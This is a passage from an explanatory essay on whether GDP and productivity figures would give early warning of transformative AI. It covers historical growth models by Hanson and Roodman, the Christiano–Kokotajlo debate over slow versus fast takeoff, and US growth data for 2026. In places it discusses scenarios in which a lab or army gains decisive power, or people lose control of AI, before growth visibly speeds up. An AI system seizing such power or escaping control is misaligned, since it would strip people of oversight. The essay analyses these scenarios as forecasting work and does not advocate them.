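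AI might also help with its own adoption. An AI agent could connect old software to new, train staff or suggest a better way to organise a department, whereas a motor couldn't redesign the factory around it. This fits Christiano's expectation that firms will develop AI products much faster than past products. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the agent still lacks the firm's unwritten knowledge, and that people will limit experiments that could harm patients, customers or whole organisations. New employees also lack this knowledge at first, but they pick it up by working at the firm. If AI agents learned to do the same, much of this barrier would fall, though nobody has shown that they can do so across most jobs.

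The most serious challenge to this case is that AI might replace workers directly, without firms having to redesign how they work. Firms already know how to give work to a person at a computer. If an AI could join video calls, read the same documents and take the same instructions, a firm could use it much like a new hire. Electric motors give some reason to doubt this, because the first ones also fitted into an existing system and the large gains came only after owners changed that system. But wages are a much larger share of costs than factory power ever was, so simply replacing workers could save far more money.

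Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI could replace workers so cleanly in most jobs. A truck driver also inspects the truck, secures the load, handles paperwork and deals with customers, and some of these tasks are harder to automate than driving on a motorway. They expect people to move into specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it. This argument is persuasive for AI that does some of a job's tasks well and others badly, but much weaker for AI that can do all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that even such AI would make human labour superfluous. New firms could also avoid having to reorganise by building their operations around AI from the start, as the builders of new factories did with electricity in the 1920s.

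Other critics object to treating AI like electricity at all. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that a gradual start doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. The essay concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035, but its author thinks AI may still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. People who agree about GDP over the next decade could therefore still disagree about most of AI's other effects.

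Slow adoption doesn't settle the argument with Kokotajlo either, because his view also depends on it, so the modest Census figures fit his account as well as Narayanan and Kapoor's. Narayanan and Kapoor find slow adoption reassuring because they think AI's risks come mainly from deployment, so people have time to respond as use spreads. But they leave military AI out of their analysis, and they expect AI research to be automated gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement takes off. If a laboratory or an army could gain decisive power from systems it never sold, slower adoption would only delay the warning signs in GDP.

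## What past economic transitions predict

Both sides accept that new technology takes a long time to affect growth, but they draw opposite conclusions from the delay. Writers who expect a slow transition note that electrification took decades to affect growth, and infer that AI will too. Kokotajlo points to European conquests that came before world growth sped up, and infers that the part of a transition that decides who holds power might not show up in GDP.

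Both inferences could be right. History can help by showing how fast earlier transitions went and what happened while growth was still low. But there have been very few such transitions, and the oldest left almost no economic records.

### Growth over ten thousand years

World growth sped up enormously over the long run, but it has slowed since 1975. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists how long each doubling of world output took from the year 0 onwards, using estimates by the economist Brad DeLong. The first took 1,000 years and the second about 600. The next six took 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that took even longer. If the earlier pattern had continued, output would now be doubling every few years.

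In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fits curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He describes the record as a few periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. His preferred version has three of these "growth modes".

| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became the largest part |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC |
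| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Farming output doubled about 250 times as fast as hunting output, and industrial output about 140 times as fast as farming output. If the next growth mode is faster than industry by a similar factor, the world economy will double every week or two. Hanson thinks that anyone who takes the pattern seriously should expect a change of this kind within a century. An alternative version of the curve, which adds four growth modes together, fits almost as well but gives a next doubling time of between about three weeks and four years.

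Hanson's preferred model combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the plain sum behind the two-part economy described earlier. A larger a makes the switch to the new mode sharper. When a is close to 0, the two modes complement each other and the switch is gradual. Hanson estimates that a was 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and only 0.094 for industry. The transition to industry, the only one with reasonably good data, was therefore gradual, which gives some support to Christiano's view that complementarity would slow an AI takeoff. That support is weaker if AI replaces workers the way farming replaced hunting.

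Even a gradual switch could take only a few years. Hanson simulates a new growth mode that doubles every 2.3 weeks and complements the old economy as industry complemented farming. It first has a noticeable effect in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6%, from 3% to about 3.2%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BC until 2040. The first year's change would be far too small to distinguish from an ordinary data revision, so GDP would give at most a few years' warning.

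The model has a mixed record. When Hanson refitted both versions using only data up to 1900, the sum of four modes forecast that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while the preferred version forecast only 22-fold. The preferred version has since overestimated growth. If industry overtook the older modes in 2020, world growth at that point should have been halfway between the farming and industrial rates, at about 5.7% a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of only 3.7% a year.

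### One curve for all of history

David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried a single curve instead. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses GWP estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019. Leaving out random shocks and a correction term, the model is

growth rate = s × output^B

The growth rate is constant if B is 0 and rises as the economy gets bigger if B is above 0. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, and the next doubling takes 68% as long as the last.

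Those shrinking doubling times add up to a finite total, so output on this curve becomes infinite on a definite date. The last doubling took 19 years. If every later doubling took 68% as long as the one before it, all of them together would take about 41 years and end in 2060. Roodman's full model gives a median date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. The date is earlier because growth in the model depends on the size of the economy, not on how fast it has recently been growing. The model implied growth of about 7% for 2020, roughly twice the average of the previous twenty years.

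Roodman takes the result as a sign that growth could rise or fall a great deal, and that the world economy is less stable than it has seemed over the last two centuries. He doesn't believe that output will become infinite. He considers AI the most plausible cause of a large acceleration. A curve like his would count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, because the doubling just before a one-year doubling takes about a year and a half.

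The model's dates deserve little trust. Roodman's less technical account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), shows twenty simulated histories that start in 10,000 BC. Output becomes infinite before 3000 BC in one of them, while in others it hasn't by AD 5000. Roodman also fitted the model to data from before a given year and compared its forecast with what happened next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, so growth in the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern. Output since 1990 has been well below what the model predicts. In *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?*, Kokotajlo notes that the predicted date has kept moving later in recent decades, and compares this to the joke that fusion power is always twenty years away.

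The obvious objection to both models is that growth in the richest countries hasn't accelerated for at least a century. American output per person has grown steadily at about 1.7% a year since 1820. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that world growth has also fallen very far behind the earlier pattern of acceleration over the last half-century. Roodman replies that economists have no equally simple theory of why growth should be constant, so a century or two of steady growth could be a temporary departure from the trend.

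The steadiness has a good explanation, though. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. From about 1880, people in richer countries started having fewer children as they got richer, which broke the link between output and population. AI could restart the loop, since a firm with more money can buy more computers and run more AI workers. Roodman's curve may then be a rough guide to how growth would behave once the loop was running again, but it isn't useful for predicting when powerful AI will arrive, because using it that way assumes the loop never stopped.

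It isn't clear that growth sped up smoothly before 1800. Roodman's figure for world output in 10,000 BC is $1.6 billion, a guess of 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a review by Ben Garfinkel, argues that the data fit a few separate jumps about as well as a steady acceleration. Christiano replied in the comments that if the world economy grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, and had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have grown about 13,000-fold in those 10,000 years. The usual estimates are far lower, so growth must have sped up at some point between the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

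But Christiano also calculated that if the estimate for the year 0 is badly wrong, and output only doubled between then and 1500, output would have risen 100-fold over the earlier 10,000 years, which is much easier to believe. One doubtful figure for the Roman era therefore makes a large difference to the case for steady acceleration. He sums up what the long-run data imply about a coming acceleration as "maybe, maybe not".

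Roodman is open to the idea of separate jumps and points out that Hanson's version also leads to explosive growth. The difference between a smooth curve and a jump matters more for how much warning people would get. On a smooth curve, growth speeds up in stages that people can observe, whereas a jump could follow centuries without unusual growth.

### A search for fast takeoffs

Christiano's test compares a one-year doubling with a four-year one, but it can be scaled to any period. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), whose corresponding author was Kokotajlo, AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in n years without having already doubled within an earlier 4n-year period. AI Impacts took GWP estimates from Wikipedia, most of which come from DeLong, and checked at each date how long the latest doubling had taken. It then checked whether,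 before that doubling began, output had ever doubled within a period up to four times as long.

In one past case, and probably a second, output doubled without an earlier doubling over a period four times as long. Both were in or near prehistory. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. The probable case is 10,000 to 4000 BC, when output doubled in 6,000 years with no record of a doubling in the 24,000 years before. AI Impacts checked this second case by extrapolation. Near the end of the earlier period, output took about 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion. At that pace, the $1.8 billion needed for a doubling would have taken 45,000 years.

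The period from 1300 to 1600 was a near miss. Output doubled in those 300 years, and it hadn't doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300. But it had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200, and then declined. AI Impacts thinks this may be a different kind of case, because part of the later growth was recovery from that decline.

These results are fragile because there are too few data points to tell when within those 6,000 years the growth took place. If most of it came after 7000 BC, output could have doubled in the 3,000 years up to 4000 BC. The doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC would then no longer count as a fast takeoff, because it would have followed a doubling that took less than 4,000 years. But the earlier doubling would look even more abrupt, so there would still be some kind of fast takeoff around the start of farming. AI Impacts also added a note in May 2020 warning that the spreadsheet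 behind the search was "temporarily wrong".

The Industrial Revolution is not among the cases. In Christiano's list of doublings, the largest drop in length from one to the next is only threefold, from 600 years to 200. A fast takeoff by his definition therefore has a precedent only in the period with the worst data, while the Industrial Revolution, which has much better data, was slow.

### How late steam appears in British growth

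Steam power affected British economic growth only long after its invention. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, uses growth accounting, which divides output growth into the parts due to more labour, more capital and better technology. He finds that steam added little to British growth before 1830, well over a century after Newcomen's engine. Its effect peaked about a hundred years after James Watt's improved design, and the technology reached its potential only with high-pressure steam, after 1850.

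Later technologies raised productivity sooner. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) compares steam in Britain with electricity and computing in the United States, and finds that computing was already making a relatively large contribution to growth before 1995. Someone who used steam to predict the timing of AI's effects would therefore probably overestimate the delay.

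Older estimates for the whole British economy showed a fairly sudden takeoff in the late eighteenth century. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley each cut these growth rates substantially, and they restated this view together in *Output growth and the British industrial revolution* (Crafts and Harley, 1992). The older estimates were too high partly because they gave too much weight to a few famous industries. Cotton output grew by about 2,200% between 1770 and 1815, and iron by 350%, while most other industries grew by between 40% and 200%. One influential index assumed that industries with no data grew at the average rate of the others, which in effect doubled the weights of cotton and iron from 6% to 12% each.

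Cotton is a good historical example of the two-part economy. It grew 2,200% in 45 years, or about 7% a year. With a 6% weight in industrial output, it added only about 0.4 percentage points a year to industrial growth, and less to growth in the whole economy. Anyone watching the cotton mills would have seen remarkable growth long before it made much difference to national output.

Later research partly reversed the revisions. Crafts accepted that more people already worked in industry in the mid-eighteenth century than he had assumed. Industry therefore added fewer workers as its output grew, so output per worker must have grown faster than he had estimated. That growth was still slower than historians had thought before the 1980s. *The sources of British economic growth since the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2023) again finds that productivity was very slow to accelerate and reached its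 first peak only in the third quarter of the nineteenth century.

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, go back much further, with a method that needs mainly wages and population. When land is scarce, more workers means lower wages, unless productivity has risen. In logarithms, their simplest version is

wage = constant + productivity − α × population

where α measures how much population growth lowers wages. They estimate it partly from the Black Death, which killed so many people that wages rose sharply. By 1630, both population and wages were back almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity can't have changed much in between. After that, wages and population began to rise together.

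Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity didn't grow before 1600, then grew about 2% a decade until 1800 and 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. Output growth accelerated more than productivity growth because steam power made production less dependent on scarce land, and they count much of that change separately from productivity.

The paper's own estimates changed considerably between drafts. In a 2021 version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), productivity grew 4% a decade from 1600 to 1810. In an intermediate draft, it grew 3% a decade until 1760 and 6% afterwards. Over two centuries, growth of 4% a decade raises productivity by 119%, while 2% raises it by 49%. An earlier series by the economic historian Gregory Clark differs even more, with productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth.

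The rise in growth from 2% to 5% a decade amounts to a change from about 0.2% to 0.5% a year. Historians with centuries of hindsight still disagree about when it happened, so people at the time could not have detected it from growth statistics, even if such statistics had existed. This supports the view that transitions are slow. It also supports Kokotajlo, since much of what mattered about industrialisation was under way while aggregate growth looked ordinary.

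### Conquest before growth

Kokotajlo's main historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, Europeans directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, dominated the oceans, and had ports and forts along the African and Asian coasts. On Roodman's graph, gross world product in 1700 still appears to be on the path it had followed since antiquity. Historians usually date the Industrial Revolution from about 1760, and Kokotajlo sees world growth really picking up around 1850.

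Kokotajlo argues that something like a point of no return had therefore passed before growth accelerated. In the year 1000, nobody could have known whether Europe, Asia or neither would dominate the world. By 1700 the answer was fairly clear, and people elsewhere could do much less to change it. Christiano has described a slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. If so, Kokotajlo says, people should expect some equivalent of the conquests before growth visibly speeds up.

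A commenter on Kokotajlo's EA Forum essay replied that European growth was already highly unusual by 1700 but that the world average hid it. He used population figures, which track output fairly well in societies where most people live near subsistence.

| Average population growth per year | Britain | Spain | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1500 to 1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
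| 1700 to 1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

Even 0.14% a year was fast by the standards of the time. Sustained from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have multiplied the population by about 4,000, but common estimates of actual growth over roughly that period are closer to 50-fold.

Kokotajlo agreed that GDP in the most advanced countries is a better measure than GWP, because growth will probably speed up in a few places first. He also accepted that the historical case supported his argument less than he had thought. But he pointed out that before 1700 an observer could not have been confident that growth had changed, and by then the conquests he had in mind had already happened.

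The two then tried scaling the example down to the present. American output would double in 15 years, then again in seven, and events would become clearly strange during the second doubling. An observer could still attribute the faster growth to recovery and noise until about year five. The commenter said this wouldn't surprise him, and that if Kokotajlo found it typical, they might not disagree about much. Kokotajlo found it plausible but thought faster scenarios were plausible too.

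The reply works well for Britain but poorly for Spain. Spain carried out much of the early conquest, yet its population grew only slightly faster between 1500 and 1700 than in the previous five centuries, and more slowly than the world's population. Someone using growth figures in 1600 to identify the next great power could easily have overlooked Spain. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity growth began only after Spain had conquered Mexico and Peru.

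Conquest may even have caused some of the growth that followed. Potatoes and maize from the Americas probably fed a large part of the later population boom in Europe and Asia. In the economic historian Robert Allen's account of the Industrial Revolution, expanding trade raised English wages, and high wages encouraged people to invent labour-saving machines. If that is right, growth was partly the result of an earlier gain in power.

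Still, this is one episode, and Kokotajlo warns against relying on it. Disease killed a large share of the people Europeans conquered in the Americas, and there may be no close equivalent with AI. The example shows that a decisive shift in power can happen without appearing in growth statistics, but not that this is usually the case.

### Which past transitions resemble AI

Forecasts from history depend heavily on which transitions count as similar. Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, and Tamay Besiroglu, who works on the economics of computing, disagree about this in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate. They ask whether AI that could do most or all of the tasks people do would cause explosive growth, meaning at least ten times the average rate of the past century for at least a decade. Ten years at 20% would produce about as much growth as ninety years at 2%. Besiroglu puts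 the chance of explosive growth at 65%, and Clancy puts it at 10% to 20%.

Clancy compares AI to electricity, modern chemistry and computers. Each transformed daily life, but American economic growth per person stayed near 2% a year throughout, so none of them stands out on a graph of it. Besiroglu prefers to compare AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, after which growth accelerated. He argues that electricity and computers couldn't replace human labour in general, but the AI he and Clancy are discussing could. More AI workers would produce more output and ideas, which would pay for more AI workers, restarting the feedback between population and growth.

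Clancy thinks automation has been doing something similar all along. He describes a model in which inventing new technology requires many different tasks, none of which can be skipped. Each task needs 1% more research time every year because new ideas get harder to find. Machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks. The two effects cancel out, so growth stays at 2% however long automation continues.

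Tasks that haven't been automated limit how fast output can grow, so explosive growth would require machines to take over about 90% of tasks quickly. Besiroglu expects this to happen, and thinks there will be enough computing power to automate 90% of tasks within a few decades of there being enough for the first 20%. He also argues that output could rise 10-fold or even 100-fold while people still do a quarter of the tasks, because firms could run vast numbers of digital workers on the rest.

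Clancy answers that firms could also have built as many industrial robots and dockside cranes as they liked, yet growth stayed steady. Besiroglu replies that those machines each automated a small piece of production and needed expensive changes around them, while AI that can do whatever a person can might take over many tasks at once. Clancy still expects a great many small obstacles, including regulation, missing data, crops that take a season to grow and customers who prefer dealing with people. No single obstacle would prevent explosive growth, but together they might. Industries that escaped them would shrink as a share of GDP.

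Clancy also notes that none of the earlier accelerations came from a sudden influx of intelligence, so Besiroglu's comparison is imperfect too. They are probably both right, but about different stages. While AI does some tasks and people do the rest, the past century of steady growth through repeated automation is strong evidence that growth will stay fairly modest. If AI could do nearly everything, including the work of building more AI, the past century would be a poor guide because none of its technologies could do that. They mostly disagree about how long the first stage would last.

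### Decades or years

Crawford guesses that the next transition will take decades, extending a pattern in which agriculture took millennia and industry took centuries. Hanson infers a much shorter transition from much the same history. *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that within a century or so the economy will switch, over five years, to doubling every month or faster.

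The gap comes largely from how the length of a transition is measured. Crawford uses calendar years, but one can also compare each transition with the doubling time of the economy in which it began. If industry took about 200 years to spread, that was 22% of the 909 years a farming economy took to double. World output now doubles in about 20 years, so a transition of the same relative length would take between four and five years. If agriculture took 5,000 years to spread, that was about 2% of a hunting economy's doubling time, which would be about five months today.

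Measuring in doublings makes sense if the obstacles to change shrink as economies speed up. Some do, since firms in a fast-growing economy build new factories sooner. But many obstacles depend little on how fast the economy grows. A factory building lasts for decades, and a clinical trial may have to follow patients for years. AI could shorten some of these waits, for instance by helping engineers test many rocket designs at once instead of one after another, as Besiroglu suggests. It is unlikely to shorten all of them enough for the whole economy to change in five years, so decades look more likely for a transition in GDP than the arithmetic of doublings implies.

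The same obstacles would slow a struggle for power much less. Kokotajlo's example is Hernán Cortés, who conquered Mexico in two years, when world output took about six centuries to double.

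## What growth and productivity figures show in 2026

The American economy grew quickly in the summer of 2026, but its growth over a full year is ordinary. If AI were already speeding up output, the United States would be a likely place to see it first, because many leading AI companies are there.

### The latest figures

Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to BEA's second estimate, released on 25 November 2026. It grew at rates of 2.5% and 2.2% in the two quarters before that. BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026) gives an April estimate of 0.5% growth for the last quarter of 2025. Over those four quarters, output rose by about 2.4%.

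The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes labour productivity for the nonfarm business sector, which leaves out farms and government. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, according to preliminary BLS figures of 5 November reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output rose 3.7% and hours worked only 0.1%.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Year to third quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | Longer average |
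|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | 2.8% | 2.1% | about 2.4% | 4.3% | about 3% since 1960 |
| Labour productivity | 3.2% | 2.3% | 2.1% | 3.6% | 1.5% from 2007 to 2019 |

Most of these numbers have already changed at least once. BEA (2026) put growth in 2025 at 2.2% in February, and BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026) lowered it to 2.1% in March. Both annual GDP figures in the table predate the September update, so BEA may have changed them again. In March, CME Group's *US* (2026) listed productivity growth of 3.0% for 2024 and 2.2% for 2025. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), a Polish news report, gives the higher November figures. BLS calculated third-quarter productivity when BEA's estimate of GDP growth was still 3.4%, so BLS will probably revise its 3.6% figure upwards.

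Growth was also fast in the third quarter of 2025, at 4.4% in BEA's April figures. BEA first estimated the next quarter's growth at 1.4%, then revised it to 0.7% and later to 0.5%. Productivity growth also spiked in the third quarter, to 5.2% in the March figures, and then averaged 2.1% over the following year. Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) describes the latest quarter as the fastest since 2023, which suggests that the September update revised growth in the third quarter of 2025 to below 4.3%.

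Growth will probably slow again. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*, cites an estimate of 2.9% for the fourth quarter, based on the monthly data available so far. If that is right, output will have grown about 3.0% between the end of 2025 and the end of 2026.

Christiano's test uses world output, which the United States can't change much on its own. If the United States produces a quarter of world output and all other countries together grow 3%, a full year of American growth at 4.3% would put world growth at 3.3%. Under the same assumptions, American output would have to grow 27% for world growth to reach 9%, which Kokotajlo counts as a noticeable acceleration.

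### How spending on AI enters GDP

BEA adds up GDP from the spending side as

GDP = consumer spending + investment + government spending + exports − imports

When a company builds a data centre or buys servers or software that it will use for years, the spending counts as investment. A household's chatbot subscription is consumer spending. But a law firm's monthly fee for an AI model is normally a running cost, like electricity. The fee adds to the AI company's value added and reduces the law firm's, so GDP rises only if the law firm produces more, saves on something else or charges its clients more.

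Real gross output, which counts sales between firms as well as final sales, rose at an annual rate of 5.0% in the second quarter of 2026, according to BEA, more than twice as fast as GDP. In private services, gross output rose 6.0% and value added only 2.5%. AI companies renting computing power from cloud companies may explain part of this gap, but many other kinds of trade between firms would have the same effect, and the figures cover only one quarter.

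The GDP formula subtracts imports because its other terms, such as investment, include spending on foreign goods. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on a data centre, including $60 billion on imported chips and other equipment. Investment rises by $100 billion and imports by $60 billion, so GDP rises by $40 billion. The imported equipment leaves GDP unchanged because the $60 billion it adds to investment is subtracted as imports.

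The two entries cancel even if the company stores the chips for a few months, because BEA counts additions to inventories as investment. It counts the chips first as inventories and later as equipment.

That $40 billion is only the direct effect. Construction workers spend their wages, and shareholders spend more when AI shares rise. Khaleej Times reports that higher-income households drove most of the growth in consumer spending, after a rising stock market made them wealthier. (AI shares were falling by November.) AI construction can also reduce other output, for instance by taking electricians away from housebuilding.

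GDP growth depends on how much spending increases, not on its level. If AI companies spend $700 billion in one year and $700 billion the next, their investment adds nothing directly to growth in the second year. A building boom can therefore raise growth for a few years and then stop doing so, even if spending doesn't fall.

Measured real growth also depends on price indexes. If spending on software rises 10% and BEA's price index for it falls 2%, real software spending rises 12.2%. If the index falls 5%, real spending rises 15.8%. BEA (2026) announced in August that it would replace the consumer price index it had used for software with a composite of three indexes, one of which covers hosting and other computing services. If the index doesn't capture improvements in AI products, measured real growth will be too low even when BEA records every dollar spent.

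### Did AI investment drive growth in 2025?

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that AI investment drove much of American growth in 2025, while Goldman Sachs estimated that it added almost nothing. Differences in how imports are treated can produce a gap that wide from the same spending.

In the illustration below, AI investment rises by $200 billion in a $30 trillion economy that grows 2.1%. Only the imported share of the extra spending changes.

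| Imported share | Added to GDP | Contribution to growth | Share of all growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports ignored | $200 billion | 0.67 points | 32% |
| 60% | $80 billion | 0.27 points | 13% |
| 90% | $20 billion | 0.07 points | 3% |

The first row measures how much of the growth in spending went to AI, while the other rows measure how much AI investment directly raised American production. GDP is meant to measure production, so subtracting imports is the better method for a claim about GDP growth, and Goldman Sachs's estimate is more accurate if most of the extra equipment was imported.

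Estimates can also differ depending on what counts as AI. Firms bought plenty of software and computers before chatbots existed, so counting all such purchases overstates AI's part. But a domestic construction firm's work on a data centre belongs in the total even after imports are subtracted.

Trade is too erratic for the headline numbers to show how much imports of AI equipment subtract from growth. In the third quarter of 2025, data-centre investment reached a record, yet net exports added about 1.6 percentage points to growth, according to NDTV Profit's *US GDP Grows 4.3% In Third Quarter, Fastest In Two Years* (2025). Changes in other trade had more than offset the equipment imports that quarter.

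The pattern is clearer in 2026. Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (2026) gives the contributions to second-quarter growth: 2.5 points from consumer spending, 0.8 from investment, 0.5 from exports and a small negative amount from government. Those add up to well over 2.2%, so imports must have subtracted roughly 1.5 points. BEA's measure of what households and firms buy, which includes foreign goods but excludes inventories, grew 4.6% in the second quarter and 5.8% in the third, each time well ahead of GDP. American demand is growing faster than American production, although these totals include imported clothes and cars as well as servers.

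Measuring growth by industry avoids the import problem because it uses value added. The information industry, which includes software, contributed 0.52 percentage points to second-quarter growth, about a quarter of the total. Construction contributed 0.14 points and utilities 0.13. Much of this had nothing to do with AI, but all of it was domestic output rather than just purchases.

AI's role in investment grew over the summer. Equipment spending rose at an annual rate of 21.8%, and Khaleej Times attributes the upgrades to business investment mostly to AI. Michael Pearce, chief US economist at the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, linked the quarter's growth to a "rampant AI boom" in dpa-AFX's *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026). He expects growth next year to depend increasingly on investment in AI, defence and inventories.

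The dispute over imports hardly matters when measuring a global takeoff. A chip that America imports from Taiwan is part of Taiwan's GDP, so the full $100 billion data centre counts towards gross world product. But it adds less than 0.1% to a world economy of over $100 trillion.

### Growth from using AI

Data centre construction shows that investors expect AI to be valuable, but it doesn't show whether AI has made other work more productive, which is much closer to what Christiano and Davidson have in mind.

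The simplest method compares productivity growth before and after AI arrived. The Tribune reports that productivity has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. By the third quarter of 2026, productivity was about 4.7% higher than it would have been at the old rate.

AI can't be responsible for all of this, because the faster period began almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Productivity growth then fell from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025 and 2.1% in the latest year, while more firms adopted AI. The annual figures don't show a growing benefit from AI, though the J-curve or other factors could have hidden one.

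Another method estimates AI's effect on productivity from how much people use it. The study of American workers discussed earlier put the productivity gain at a quarter of AI's share of work hours. Its highest estimate for August 2024 was a gain of about 0.9%, less than a fifth of the extra 4.7%. At the same rate of benefit, people would have to use AI for about 19% of their work hours to account for all of the 4.7%.

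Usage has grown since 2024 and the tools are much better, so 0.9% is probably too low for 2026. If each hour of AI use brought the same benefit as before, AI's share of work hours would need to rise by four percentage points every year to add one point to annual productivity growth. That is possible for a few years. This calculation also counts only time saved, and a worker who finishes early doesn't necessarily produce more.

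This kind of help can raise productivity only so far, though. Even if people used AI in every hour they worked and got 25% more done, that one-time gain, spread over ten years, would add 2.3 points a year to productivity growth. That would be a historic boom, but far slower than a four-year doubling. Explosive growth needs AI that does the work itself, so that output can grow without more human hours.

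The third-quarter figures look a little like that, with output up 3.7% and hours almost flat. Labour's share of output also fell to 53.0%, its lowest since the series began in 1947, which would be expected if AI were replacing workers. But when demand is strong, firms often get more from their existing staff, and profits tend to rise faster than wages. Manufacturing productivity grew only 0.3%, so the gains came from elsewhere. That fits a technology that mainly helps with office work, though it also fits many other explanations.

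The contribution from using AI is therefore probably positive, but probably still a fraction of a percentage point a year. It could be somewhat larger without showing up in the data, since BLS raised its second-quarter figure from 1.4% to 2.1% in a single revision.

### What ordinary growth proves

Ordinary growth might seem to be evidence against Christiano's view. How strong that evidence is depends on how unlikely his view made ordinary growth in 2026, compared with the alternatives. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

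new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation on one view ÷ probability on the other)

Christiano expects growth to speed up before people could lose control of AI, while Kokotajlo expects it to speed up only afterwards. In an example with invented numbers, someone starts by giving each view a 50% chance. They put the chance of American growth staying below 5% in 2026 at 95% if Christiano is right and 98% if Kokotajlo is right. If growth does stay below 5%, the odds become 0.95 to 0.98, and the probability of Christiano's view falls from 50% to 49.2%.

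Growth of 5% or more would have had a 5% chance on Christiano's view and a 2% chance on Kokotajlo's. Seeing it would have raised the probability of Christiano's view from 50% to 71%. Ordinary growth leaves that probability close to 50%.

The lack of explosive growth so far is evidence against predictions that it would have happened by now. It is weaker evidence about the next few years, because growth in the two-part economy with quadrupling AI output was still below 4% four years before output doubled in a single year.

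Ordinary growth would be much stronger evidence against Christiano's view if AI became far more capable. Suppose that by 2029 AI can readily do most work done at a computer, and growth is still below 5%. If that combination had a 30% chance on Christiano's view and an 80% chance on Kokotajlo's, someone who began with even odds between the two would move to 3 to 8, giving Christiano's view a 27% chance. GDP figures are most useful for this argument alongside a measure of what AI can do.

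They are much less useful for choosing between Kokotajlo and people who expect a slow transition, since both sides expect modest growth for years.

### Readings that would separate the views

None of these views comes with a fixed date, so the thresholds and dates below are rough judgements. The thresholds use growth over a full year because a single quarter is too noisy.

| Reading | When to check | What it would support |
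|---|---|---|
| American productivity grows over 4% in a year while AI investment has stopped rising | Early 2028, with figures for 2027 | Large gains from using AI, as Christiano expects |
| American GDP grows over 5% in a year, without a recession to rebound from | Early 2029, with figures for 2028 | Growth speeding up early |
| American growth stays below 3.5% although AI can readily do most computer work | Early 2030, with figures for 2029 | Kokotajlo's view or a slow transition |
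| World growth reaches 9% while people can still control AI | Any year | Christiano over Kokotajlo |
| Growth surges and then falls while output of AI-made goods keeps soaring | The 2030s | The weighting effect |

The first row includes a condition about AI investment to rule out a building boom as the source of growth. A slump in that investment would also help test for one. If data-centre construction stopped growing and productivity kept rising quickly, the gains would have to come from the use of AI or from something unrelated to it. If construction and productivity growth fell together, much of the earlier growth was probably construction.

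Economists' expectations for very capable AI differ so much, as the forecasts of Clancy, Besiroglu and Trammell show, that almost any of these readings would surprise some economists. Forecasters also struggle with much easier questions. In November, economists polled by Reuters expected BEA to report third-quarter growth of 3.5%, which was 0.8 points too low, even though the quarter had ended eight weeks earlier.

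## Indicators that might move before GDP

Full-year growth figures probably won't distinguish between the rival views before 2028. Other measures might do so earlier, such as who earns the income from production, what firms are buying and the interest rate investors demand on thirty-year loans. Researchers can also test AI systems directly. A good early indicator would move well before output does and would rarely move for reasons unrelated to AI, but no existing indicator does both well.

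### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2021) counts growth above 20% a year as a singularity, a threshold almost equal to the pace of Christiano's four-year doubling.

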